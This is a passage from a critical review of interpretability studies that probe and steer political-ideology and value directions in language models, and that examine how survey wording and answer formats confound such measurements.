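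Kim and colleagues probed individual attention heads, small components that collect information from earlier tokens, rather than whole layers. These models have 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total, and each head outputs 128 numbers. They trained a probe on each head using half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Each probe had 276 politicians to train on, only 128 weights, and a penalty on large weights, so it was much less able to fit the labels by chance than a probe trained on a hundred countries would be.

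| | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best head, shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best head, non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Same 32 heads, news outlets | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

The numbers are rank correlations between predicted and actual scores. The result for shuffled scores is above zero because it is the highest from 1,024 heads. With 276 politicians in each half, chance alone would typically move a single head's correlation about 0.04 away from zero, and the largest of 1,024 would be about 0.14. The real correlations are far higher. Non-linear probes did no better overall, which suggests a straight line captures most of the information these heads contain about the score.

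Kim and colleagues also tested whether probes could fit any systematic label. They replaced each score $y$ with $\sin(10y)$, which scrambles the order, and the best correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.56. They were still well above the result for shuffled scores, perhaps because the new labels partly reflect party. A score of −0.4 becomes 0.76 and a score of 0.5 becomes −0.96, so a probe that can tell a typical Democrat from a typical Republican will also do fairly well on the new labels.

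### How much of the score is party?

A correlation of 0.85 sounds like a fine-grained measure of ideology, but most of it could come from party alone. Suppose that the two parties are the same size and that every Democrat is to the left of every Republican, which is close to the truth in recent Congresses. A probe that sorts everyone into the right party and then orders them at random within it would have a rank correlation of 0.75. If it also gets some of the order within parties right, with an average correlation of $r$, the total becomes

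$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,r$$

The best single heads, whose overall correlation is about 0.85, would then have a correlation of about 0.4 within parties, and the averages of 32 heads would have one of about 0.5. (These calculations are not from the paper.) So the probes seem to capture some differences among Democrats and among Republicans, but much less precisely than the headline figure suggests. Even the within-party correlations might partly reflect how strongly the model associates a name with its party. For example, Elizabeth Warren may score further left than a moderate colleague because more of the text about her mentions Democrats.

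In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) tested how much the model gets from the name. Nourji first repeated the experiment with Llama-2 and two newer models, then asked the models to write the same names backwards, a task unrelated to politics.

| Best head | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by a member of Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
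| Reversing the letters of the same names | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Statement by a member of the European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

When a model is asked to spell Kamala Harris's name backwards, its activations predict her voting record, even though the task requires no knowledge of her politics. This is probably because a model retrieves facts about a well-known person whenever it processes the name. Names also hint at gender and ethnicity, which differ between the two parties' members. The letter-reversal results are close to the 0.75 that a probe would score from party alone.

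This is the same confound as with country names, but the political prompts still raised the correlation, by 0.08 for Llama-2, 0.14 for Qwen and 0.20 for Llama-3.1. In the simple model above, this is roughly the gain from knowing something about a politician's place within their party as well as the party itself. Because of the confound, we can't tell from a successful probe whether the language model has adopted a conservative point of view to write as Rand Paul or has merely recognised him as a Republican.

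### News outlets and other parliaments

Kim and colleagues' results for news outlets are better evidence of something more general. They applied the 32 best probes, without further training, to prompts that asked for a statement from each of 400 American outlets. They compared the predictions with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst rate articles. The correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 can't come from memorised scores of politicians, because news outlets don't have voting records. The model might still place Fox News by its association with Republicans, but that association would at least cover both people and organisations.

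Zhang's (2026) master's thesis extended this to images. It trains probes on politicians' names in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes text and images, and applies them to the model's activations for images. Scores for 550 official portraits correlated with the politicians' voting records at 0.54, and average scores for the images that members posted on Twitter correlated at 0.58. Zhang notes that the model may recognise some of the faces, so the portraits could have the same problem as the names. Recognition is less likely to fully explain the Twitter result, because those images include rallies, crowds and memes, though many would also show the politician who posted them.

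Outside the United States, the results are weaker. Kim and colleagues applied Llama-2's probes to 411 political parties from around the world, whose positions had been estimated from their manifestos. The correlation was 0.53 overall, above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and negative in some other countries. Most countries have only a few parties, so a correlation for one country can easily be high or low by chance, but the four highest reported are all from English-speaking countries.

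Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament, using scores that political scientists had calculated from the members' votes with the method used for Congress. The correlations were lower than for Congress in all three models. Even when the models were reversing the letters of American legislators' names, their activations predicted those legislators' politics better than they predicted European legislators' politics when the models were preparing a political statement. Probes for the American Congresses of the same years reached correlations of 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data doesn't explain the difference. Nourji suggests that the models have read less about members of the European Parliament, and that the European left-right axis may not match the American one.

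The heads that predicted American scores best also tended to predict European scores best. The correlation between the two rankings of heads was 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 when one of the tasks was letter reversal. Nourji takes this as evidence of a partially shared structure. But the European probes had their own weights, so their directions could be quite different from the American ones. A head that carries biographical facts about a named politician would rank highly in both cases, even if it represented a Republican and a French conservative in unrelated ways. Applying the American probes directly to the European politicians would show whether the directions are shared.

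### Steering what a model writes

Kim and colleagues also used the probes' weights as steering vectors. They asked each model for statements on nine issues, such as immigration and gun control, and added the vectors to between 16 and 96 heads at once while the model wrote. GPT-4o rated the political slant of all 1,134 statements. Its ratings of a sample of 21 closely matched the average ratings of ten people from across the political spectrum.

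When Kim and colleagues steered at least 64 attention heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 for Llama-2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and worst on free speech and trust in science. At strengths beyond those they used, fewer than 40 percent of the texts were coherent.

Some steered texts contradict themselves. When steered to the right, Llama-2 wrote that all individuals should be able to marry someone of their choice, regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. This may simply be a small model failing to stay coherent, but it looks more like conservative material added to a liberal answer than a consistent conservative view.

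The vectors also worked on two events from after Llama-2's training data ended, an American law on nuclear energy and a strike by car workers. Given a neutral summary of the nuclear law, the model wrote in support of it under both kinds of steering, but it wrote about greenhouse gases and marginalised communities when steered left and about dependence on Russia and China when steered right. The model can't have copied these arguments from commentary on the law, so the vectors must affect how it applies existing political themes to new material.

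Kim and colleagues found that the later heads in Llama-2 contain information about ideology, but that steering them has almost no effect on what the model writes. Many heads predict politicians' scores, in the early and middle layers as well as the later ones. One head in layer 26 is among the ten best in the model, with a correlation of 0.84. But the correlation between steering and rated slant was 0.54 when they steered only the heads in layers 1 to 21, and −0.02 when they steered only those in layers 22 to 32. Part of the reason may be that few layers remain to act on the change. It may also be that the earlier layers have already determined what the model will write, and the later heads only carry a record of this.

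### Judging bias and predicting votes

If the direction represents a political outlook that the model applies generally, steering along it should also affect tasks other than writing statements. Zhang (2025) tested this in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, using the same three models that Nourji later used.

In the first task, the models judged whether 240 statements were liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the names of 40 members of Congress on six issues. Zhang steered the models at seven strengths from left to right and calculated the correlation between strength and the average label. In Zhang's reading, a negative correlation means that a model steered to the left called more statements conservative. (The scoring that the paper gives for the labels would reverse the signs, but its detailed results for Llama-2 fit this reading.)

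| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Llama-2 called most of the statements conservative when 32 heads were steered far to the left, and liberal when the same heads were steered far to the right. Zhang compares this to a change in point of view, since most other people look conservative to someone on the far left.

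Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite, calling more statements liberal when steered to the left. Zhang suggests that this model has merged its own leaning with its perception of bias, but the vector might also just make the word "liberal" more likely, whatever the question. Each correlation in the table comes from only seven averages, so it would have to be above about 0.75 or below about -0.75 to stand out from chance, and five of the fifteen are not. The correlations also don't measure the size of the effect, since an average that rises slightly but steadily would give a correlation close to 1.

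The second task was a simulated vote. In 40 differently worded prompts, Zhang asked the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative and choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden almost regardless of how Zhang steered the model. With the conservative persona, Llama-3.1 moved in the expected direction, Qwen hardly moved, and Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered to the right.

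From this, Zhang concludes that political ideology has several partly separate representations, one of which governs how a model discusses politics and another how it predicts votes. The voting task isn't a good test of this conclusion, though it could still be true. The prompt begins the model's answer with "The person would most likely vote for", so the model is answering a factual question about someone else. American liberals mostly vote for Democrats, and conservatives know this as well as liberals do, so a model that had become more conservative should still predict that a liberal will vote for Biden. Zhang's thesis offers another explanation, that naming the persona may fix the model's position so firmly that steering can change little.

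The results for Llama-2 are harder to explain. Pushing the model to the right made it call more statements liberal and predict more votes for Biden. A change in point of view would explain the judgements about bias, but not why a conservative voter would switch to Biden. Perhaps the vector has the reverse effect whenever Llama-2 has to name one of two sides in a few words. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of vector made the same model's longer statements more conservative, as intended.

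In a third task, Zhang asked Llama-2 to rewrite the 240 statements to be politically neutral. Steering the model left or right made the rewrites lean the same way. Its rewrite of a statement about transgender rights and privacy referred to "systemic oppression" when the model was steered left, and became incoherent when it was steered right. This task is much more like ordinary writing than the vote is, which may be why the direction carried over to it.

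### Party in the text of tweets

All these probes started from names, whereas Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probes predict the author's party from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of each tweet. The input omits the author's name, though tweets may still mention the author's state, colleagues or slogans.

Tam measures success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5. At layer 18 of 32, the probe's AUC was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets it wasn't trained on. The usual steering vector, which is the difference between the average Republican and average Democratic activations, reached only 0.715.

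Tam reads this gap as evidence that partisanship takes up more than one dimension. But even with a single partisan direction, a probe can do better by cancelling out disturbances such as a tweet's topic, so the gap doesn't show how many dimensions there are. The gap is still a reason to be careful with studies that use averages to measure how a model represents a value, since a weak result may come from the method.

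When Tam simply asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4 percent of the time. This looks much worse than 0.945, but accuracy and AUC are different measures. Suppose that a third of the tweets have no partisan content, like the "Happy Festivus" that Rand Paul posts every December, and that the probe gives all of these the same middling score and ranks the rest perfectly. Two such tweets from different parties then tie, which counts as half, and every other comparison comes out right. The AUC is

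$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = 0.944$$

The accuracy would be only 83 percent, because the probe is guessing on a third of the tweets and gets half of those wrong. A fairer comparison is therefore roughly 83 percent against 64 percent.

Tam reads the remaining gap as evidence that the model has more partisan information than its answers show and uses it implicitly in tone and framing. A simpler possibility is that the probe did better because it was trained on well over 100,000 labelled tweets, while the model was given no examples. The probe could have learned that tweets about the tax authorities in 2022 were mostly Republican, using topics that the model represents but doesn't connect with a party. It might also have learned to recognise individual politicians by their style, because each wrote hundreds of tweets on average. Putting all of a politician's tweets in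 either the training set or the test set would prevent this, but Tam doesn't describe doing so.

### Taking the direction out

Tam's study is also one of the few here that removes a direction as well as adding it. Tam steered the model on 150 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences about contested policies, and printed a selection of the results. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with a description of fairer coverage for all Americans when steered left, and with a prediction of a "nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Its output also included made-up quotations attributed to real politicians and experts. Steering left or right made little difference to its answers about which car to buy or how to power a home.

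Steering didn't always have the expected effect. The model wrote against repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam steered it. On adding judges to the Supreme Court, a mainly Democratic idea, steering left produced an invented warning from Barack Obama against it, while steering right produced an argument that it would be constitutional. Tam describes the effects as systematic, but doesn't count how often they went in the expected direction.

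Ablation was even less consistent. With the partisan component removed, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally, as a senator from Vermont and a presidential candidate. But it called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and its text about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam offers three explanations: the model's lean may be spread throughout its weights, partisanship may occupy several directions, only one of which the probe found, or later layers may rebuild what ablation removed at layer 18.

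The printed examples also compare ablation with steering but not with the model's ordinary answers, so we can't tell what ablation changed. A single answer is weak evidence of partisan lean, because a neutral model could still continue a sentence about Medicare for All with an argument for or against it. To tell whether a model is neutral, we would need to count how often it takes each side over many attempts.

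Finally, setting a text's position along a direction to zero doesn't necessarily make the text neutral. If Republican tweets averaged 5 along the direction and Democratic ones averaged 3, the neutral point would be 4, and moving a text to 0 would put it far beyond the average Democratic tweet. Setting every text to the midpoint between the two averages would avoid this.

### Several dimensions in one

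Tam used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, and the most partisan features looked like separate talking points. One was active on Republican tweets about the tax authorities, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and another on Democratic tweets about voting rights. A left-right direction could be a sum of many such features, just as the scores from Congress combine every issue that divides the parties.

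Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single left-right axis mixes political positions that should be kept separate. France's National Front, for example, is usually called far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies. They divide politics into four dimensions, each with a left and a right end: economic (equality or markets), diplomatic (global or national), civil (liberty or authority) and social (progress or tradition). They had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements on each dimension about 970 news headlines, then used these statements to compute vectors in eight models.

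In layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the vector for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a similarity of 0.85 with the vector for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the similarity was −0.17. Hu and colleagues conclude that early layers mix up the concepts and later layers separate them. The 0.85 may exaggerate the mixing, because the vectors follow the main direction of variation in the differences between left and right statements, and in an early layer this variation could reflect wording or length instead of politics. Even at their best layers, vectors of this kind classified new statements from this model with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 96 percent for probes.

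Their test on unfamiliar material is more convincing. A probe trained on a single left-right axis did well on new statements of the same kind, but its accuracy fell on statements from a political quiz and a media-bias test, while probes for the separate dimensions stayed accurate. The single-axis probe had probably learned the mix of issues in its training statements, which the new material didn't share. Differences in the mix of issues could also explain why the American direction transfers unevenly to parties in other countries.

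Hu and colleagues count low similarity between vectors from different dimensions as success, which makes sense for building precise tools. But Americans who favour higher taxes on the rich also tend to favour abortion rights, so a model that had absorbed the structure of American opinion should show some similarity between left-wing positions on different dimensions. As with Dang and colleagues' entanglement ratios, we can't say whether the model has the right amount of similarity without knowing how strongly these positions are related in people.

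### Why steering one task may not affect another

The American studies provide strong evidence that a political dimension can be read from models' activations, at least for well-known American politicians and news outlets. They also provide evidence that adding this direction to the activations changes what models write. The evidence that the models' arrangement resembles the human one is weaker, because positions on a single line can be compared only by their order. The probes recover the division between the parties very well, but the order within each party only moderately well.

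None of the experiments shows that models use the direction in their own choices. Tam suggests that a model infers a user's politics and adjusts its answers to match, but the steering prompts gave no information about a user, and Tam added the partisan shift manually. To support the claim, an experiment would have to give the model hints about a user and check whether cancelling the hints' effect on the direction changes the answers.

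Hu and colleagues found that steering seemed to shift a model's internal activations without a matching change in its final answer. They asked Mistral-7B whether raising taxes on the rich to help the poor would have a positive or negative social impact, and converted the activations at each layer into the words they made most likely. When they steered the model to the right, "negative" became the most likely word in the later layers. In the last two layers, it was replaced by "subject", which would begin an answer such as "This is a subjective question". The conversion is only approximate before the final layer, but the result suggests that training to avoid political opinions can override steering in the last layers.

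The effect of pushing a model along a direction depends on the task as well as the direction. When the model writes freely about immigration, many continuations are plausible, and a push toward either side can change which one it writes. When it predicts how a liberal will vote, one answer is already far more likely than the other. When it is about to decline to give an opinion, the push may have no effect. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, also concludes that alignment training changes surface behavior but leaves the internal partisan structure intact.

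This makes it risky to infer a model's own politics from its position on the axis. Kim and colleagues had their three models write 90 essays each on the same nine issues, without steering them or naming a politician. On average, the probes placed all three slightly on the conservative side, at 0.05 for Llama-2 and Vicuna and 0.14 for Mistral. But when the unsteered models wrote statements of opinion on the same issues, GPT-4o rated all three as leaning liberal. The prompts were different, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. However, the probes learned their scale from prompts about named politicians, so its zero point may not mean "neutral" when a model writes as itself.

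## How much structure comes from the wording of questions

When the value directions in a model resemble the pattern in people's survey answers, the wording of the questions may be the reason. Questions about related values tend to use related words, and language models represent related words similarly. A model could therefore reproduce part of a survey's structure without any information about the people who answered it.

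### Predicting how answers will correlate

The semantic theory of survey response holds that answers to two questions correlate largely because the questions overlap in meaning. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) introduces the theory with the statements "today is Monday" and "tomorrow is Tuesday". If we asked people on random days whether each statement is true, their answers would correlate almost perfectly, and we would need no psychology to explain it.

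The study tested the theory on four groups of respondents in Norway. Two kinds of algorithm scored how similar each pair of questions was. One learned from the contexts in which words appear in newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and the other used a database of word relations compiled by linguists. A regression then used these scores to predict the correlations between people's answers.

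| Questionnaires | Respondents | Variance in correlations explained by wording | Same, also knowing which scale each question belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1,649 employees of a financial company | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 255 employees of a research agency | 53% | 68% |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 981 members of the armed forces | 47% | 87% |
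| Personality | 5,332 business students | 0.4% | not reported |

Some of the 79 percent comes from leadership theory rather than the wording of the questions. The algorithms couldn't recognise opposites, so they rated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar. Arnulf and colleagues therefore gave a negative sign to pairs of questions that leadership theory expects to conflict. This sign was correct for 255 of the 264 negatively correlated pairs in the first survey.

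The exception is the personality test, where the usual five factors were clear in the students' answers but the algorithms detected almost nothing. Better tools have since narrowed this gap. A sentence-embedding model turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers, and it is trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) used a different personality questionnaire, with 50 questions answered by 874,434 people. The similarity between the questions' lists had a correlation of 0.46 with how similarly people answered them, which is about 21 percent of the variance.

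In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan trained an embedding model further on the correlations between real survey answers. They tested it on 246 questions that 387 Americans had answered. Its predictions correlated at 0.59 with the observed correlations between questions, compared with 0.33 for the same model without the extra training. For whole scales, which average several questions, its predictions correlated at 0.84 with the observed correlations.

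Accuracy varied greatly by subject. The correlation was 0.75 in occupational psychology but only 0.34 in attitudes, the domain closest to the questions behind the cultural map. Wording would account for about 12 percent of the variance among attitude questions. This may understate the influence of wording, because the training data came mostly from personality research.

### Two factors without any respondents

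Four invented statements show how factor analysis can find structure in questions that nobody has answered:

1. I keep up my family's customs.
2. I respect the customs of my ancestors.
3. I look for new adventures.
4. I enjoy new and exciting experiences.

Suppose an embedding model gives the two statements about customs a cosine similarity of 0.8, the two about novelty also 0.8, and every other pair 0.2:

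$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.2&0.2\\0.8&1&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&1&0.8\\0.2&0.2&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

We can treat this table as if it held correlations between people's answers. The weighted sum with the most variance gives all four statements a weight of 0.5 and accounts for 2.2 of the 4 units of variance. The next gives 0.5 to the statements about customs and −0.5 to those about novelty, and accounts for another 1.4, bringing the total to 90 percent. A varimax rotation then produces one factor for customs and one for novelty. Each statement correlates at 0.94 with its own factor and 0.11 with the other. A researcher might well name the factors "tradition" and "stimulation".

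People's answers would probably show a different pattern, because tradition and stimulation conflict in Schwartz's theory. Answers to statements from different pairs might correlate at −0.3. The strongest component would then be a dimension with customs at one end and novelty at the other, accounting for 2.4 of the 4 units, whereas customs and novelty are separate topics in the text.

Real embeddings have the same weakness. In Hommel and Arslan's model, before the extra training, "I am the life of the party" was about as similar to "I keep in the background" (0.35) as to "I make friends easily" (0.32). In Yanitski and Westbury's data, questions worded as opposites on the same trait had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.57 for questions about different traits.

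Subtracting the average from a set of embeddings can make separate topics look like opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average from their value vectors. Doing the same to the four embeddings changes the similarity within each pair from 0.8 to 0.56, and between pairs from 0.2 to −0.78. The embeddings for customs and novelty then point in nearly opposite directions, although the original embeddings contained no information about a conflict. Negative similarities between centred vectors are therefore weak evidence that a model represents two values as conflicting.

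### Artefact of wording or trace of people's values

These results may mean that questionnaires partly measure language. *What are we really measuring?* argues that if a language model with no psychological life can predict the structure of people's answers, that structure may come more from the wording of the questions than from the traits they are supposed to measure. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* raises the concern that questionnaires whose results follow from their wording may miss differences between cultures, because similarities calculated from English text also predicted Norwegian answers.

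But similar wording can only explain why a person answers two questions alike, not which answer they give to the first. Someone who knows English perfectly still can't tell what day it is from the two statements about Monday and Tuesday. In the same way, wording may help to explain why two questions about religion fall on the same axis of the cultural map, but it can't explain why Jordan and Sweden are so far apart along that axis.

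On the other reading, language carries the structure because people's values shaped what they wrote. *SEMbeddings* connects this idea to the lexical hypothesis in personality psychology, according to which the most important differences between people become part of the language used to describe them. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, in *AI Psychometrics*, similarly describe training text as containing "sediments" of its writers' personalities, values and beliefs. If writers who praise faith also tend to praise obedience, a model trained on their work could place the two close together, even though the words' definitions don't connect them.

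Some evidence favours this second reading. *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen, 2018) found that language from the business press best explained answers about leadership, while language from ordinary newspapers seemed to explain those about motivation. If only dictionary meanings mattered, the source of the text should make little difference. However, the result for leadership may arise simply because business magazines publish more about it, which gives an algorithm more to learn from.

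The two readings are easiest to separate where the wording of questions groups them differently from people's answers. Yanitski and Westbury describe a Japanese study of psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the text of the questions, plausibly because the same people suffer from both. In their own example, by contrast, the text analysis merged most questions about extraversion with several about agreeableness, which are separate in people's answers.

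The traits found in text also depend on the method. Yanitski and Westbury's analysis recovered openness better than any other factor, but *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, which extracts correlations between adjectives from language models, recovered it only weakly and inconsistently.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) concludes that models capture part of the deeper structure of human belief systems, though a model can do this without holding those beliefs.

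### Models' answers as data

Researchers can also give a model a questionnaire many times and analyse its answers as they would a population's, but this method adds its own artefacts.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 25 questions from an American census survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. All of the models were biased towards or away from the option labelled "A", and small models chose it especially often. Averaging over different orders of the options removed this bias, and the base models then gave almost equal probability to every answer. Equal probabilities are reasonable for many of these questions, because they ask about personal facts, such as sex and health insurance, that don't apply to a language model.

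The same problem affected comparisons on opinion questions, including some from the World Values Survey. Models seemed most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly divided. Suppose 55 percent of people in one country and 90 percent in another say yes to a question. A model that answers at random is 5 percentage points from the first country and 40 from the second, so it appears to share the first country's culture.

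A model's preference for options in a particular position can also create a dimension. Suppose its tendency to choose the first option varies from prompt to prompt and contributes as much variance to each answer as the question's content does. The answers to two questions with unrelated content will then correlate at 0.5. If one question lists its options in reverse, the correlation becomes −0.5. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor that reflects only the order of the options.

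Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that changing a question's format can shift a model's answers by more than people's answers typically vary between countries. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions, and changed only the order of the options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

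They also asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save lives in one country or another. It favoured some countries when it had to choose, but answered "no preference" in every comparison when that option was available. Dang and colleagues' scenarios also force a choice, so they would hide indifference too. A neutral answer doesn't prove indifference, though, because training may have taught the model to avoid ranking nationalities even if it favours some.

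Newer models still give answers that are too uniform. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on World Values Survey questions for ten countries or territories. The simulated respondents varied far less than the real ones. The researchers then described a real respondent's values to the model, based on that person's answers to the cultural map's questions. This made the country averages more accurate and the answers more varied, but a large gap remained.

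To close it, Abels and colleagues adjust the probability $p_k$ that the model gives to each answer $r_k$:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}$$

Raising $T$ above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and $\beta$ then tilts them so that the average answer stays the same. Suppose a simulated respondent gives the answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 5, 90 and 5 percent. With $T=2$ these become 16, 68 and 16 percent, and the average is still 2.

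This makes the spread of answers to each question more realistic, but it doesn't correct the correlations between answers. If the simulation draws each answer separately, the extra variation in one answer is unrelated to that in another. Doubling the variance of both answers this way would halve their correlation. A simulated population can therefore have realistic averages and spreads but the wrong dimensions.

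### When models reproduce the human correlations

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave six models Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire 300 times for each kind of prompt. They used the correlations between the answers to draw a chart in which values that rise and fall together lie close to each other. They compared it with the same kind of chart for 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups by summing the squared distances between matching points.

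| Prompt | Distance from the human chart (0 is a perfect match) |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Answer as a person with a given name | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Answer as a persona that the model invented | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Answer as a person who holds a given value | 0.10 to 0.23 |

When given no role, the models either gave nearly the same answers every time or answered inconsistently about the same value. The human pattern appeared reliably only when the prompt named a value, such as protecting the natural environment. The models then gave high scores to that value and its neighbours on the circle, and low scores to values on the opposite side.

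This alone is enough to produce a circle. The scores roughly followed a wave, so suppose that a value at angle $\theta$ gets a score of $\cos(\theta-\varphi)$ when the prompt names the value at angle $\varphi$. If the prompts cover the whole circle evenly, the correlation between the scores of two values at angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ is

$$r = \cos(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

When a prompt tells a model to answer as a person who holds a named value, the model can reproduce the circular arrangement of values found in surveys just by knowing which other values suit that person. It doesn't need priorities of its own, and its answers when it had no role to play suggest that it had no consistent ones.

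Some of this knowledge could come from wording. Rozen and colleagues took the phrases in their prompts from a different questionnaire, which avoids direct repetition, but both questionnaires describe the same values. One could measure the effect by scoring each item on how similar its embedding is to that of the phrase in the prompt, then redrawing the chart. Vocabulary alone may not be enough, however. Rozen and colleagues note that earlier studies, which mostly counted words in newspapers and social media, found values in text but not always the relationships that Schwartz's theory predicts.

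### Controls for wording

Paraphrasing is the easiest control, but as with the value vectors compared with Schwartz's circle, it only rules out dependence on exact phrases.

Reversed items, which state the opposite of another item, also test whether a model's answers reflect a value or just a tendency to agree. For example, a survey could include both "I keep up my family's customs" and "I see no reason to keep up my family's customs". A model that tends to agree with everything will accept both, while one whose answers reflect a commitment to tradition will accept only the first. The same pair can distinguish a direction inside the model for the topic of customs from a direction for valuing customs, because only the second would separate the two statements.

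Researchers can also use similar vocabulary in statements that express different values, for example by writing them all about one family festival. One person wants to celebrate it as their grandparents did, another to try something new, a third to invite neighbours in need, and a fourth to impress the guests. If a model groups statements by topic, these four should be close together. If it still arranges them in the order of Schwartz's circle, shared words are less likely to explain that order.

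The most general control is a text-embedding baseline. Researchers would run the same texts through an embedding model, process the embeddings in the same way as the activations, including any centring, and measure how well they match the human pattern. They would then use a partial correlation to measure how well the activations match the human pattern after controlling for the embeddings. For example, if the activations correlate with the human pattern at 0.50, the embeddings correlate with it at 0.46, and the activations correlate with the embeddings at 0.80, the partial correlation is 0.25.

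Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, applied such a control to psychological traits. They used 16 measures, including empathy and loneliness, from questionnaires that 272 Taiwanese students had completed. To find a direction for loneliness, they gave a model full sets of questionnaire answers in which the loneliness items were either all at their maximum or all at their minimum, and the other answers were random. They recorded the model's activations as it answered open questions, such as how it spends a weekend, and took the average difference between the two conditions.

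In the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the similarities between these directions correlated with the correlations between the students' scores. The figure was 0.66 at the best-matching layer and 0.51 at a layer chosen by a fixed rule. None of the seven base models exceeded 0.14. Abootorabi and colleagues found the opposite effect of instruction tuning on Schwartz's values, but they used written arguments. Hsu and colleagues' method requires a model to play a person described in the prompt, which instruction-tuned models probably do better than base models.

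Controlling for the similarity of the questions' wording changed the match by less than 0.03 in every model. This suggests that wording doesn't explain the match, but the measure of wording may have been too weak to test this. The same control barely changed the match between the models' answers and the students' correlations, which suggests that the measure predicted the students' answers poorly. Hsu and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each trait and don't describe correcting for questions worded in the opposite direction, so the measure may not have captured that loneliness and life satisfaction are opposed.

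A model like Hommel and Arslan's, which has learned to recognise opposites, would be a harder baseline to beat. But it also learned from people's answers, so failing to beat it wouldn't prove that the structure came from wording alone. It would be best to report results against both kinds of baseline, and separately for pairs of questions whose answers are related differently than their wording suggests, such as happiness and petition-signing on the cultural map.

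## Telling a direction the model uses from one that can only be read

A value direction could pass every control for wording and still have no effect on what the model writes. Researchers can't easily use probes or steering vectors to distinguish such a direction from one the model uses. A hypothetical model with two numbers per activation shows why.

Suppose a model reads texts about four countries. One number in its activations, the secular number, measures how far a text favours secular arrangements. Another, the Nordic number, measures how Scandinavian the text sounds. The model then chooses whether a company should replace or keep its religious holidays. The logit gap (the logit for replacing them minus the logit for keeping them) always equals the secular number. The Nordic number has no effect on the choice.

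| Text | Secular number | Nordic number | Country's survey score | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

A probe trained on the survey scores gives each number a weight of 0.5 and fits all four countries perfectly. Each number alone correlates with the scores at 0.89, so the probe doesn't show that the model leaves one of them unused.

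Steering along the probe's direction, (1, 1), doesn't reveal that the model ignores the second coordinate either. Adding (1, 1) raises every logit gap by 1, so the model becomes more secular. But adding (1, 0) raises the gaps just as much, and adding (0, 1) does nothing. The secular texts average (2, 2) and the traditional ones (−2, −2), so a vector built from the difference between these averages also points along (1, 1) and has the same flaw.

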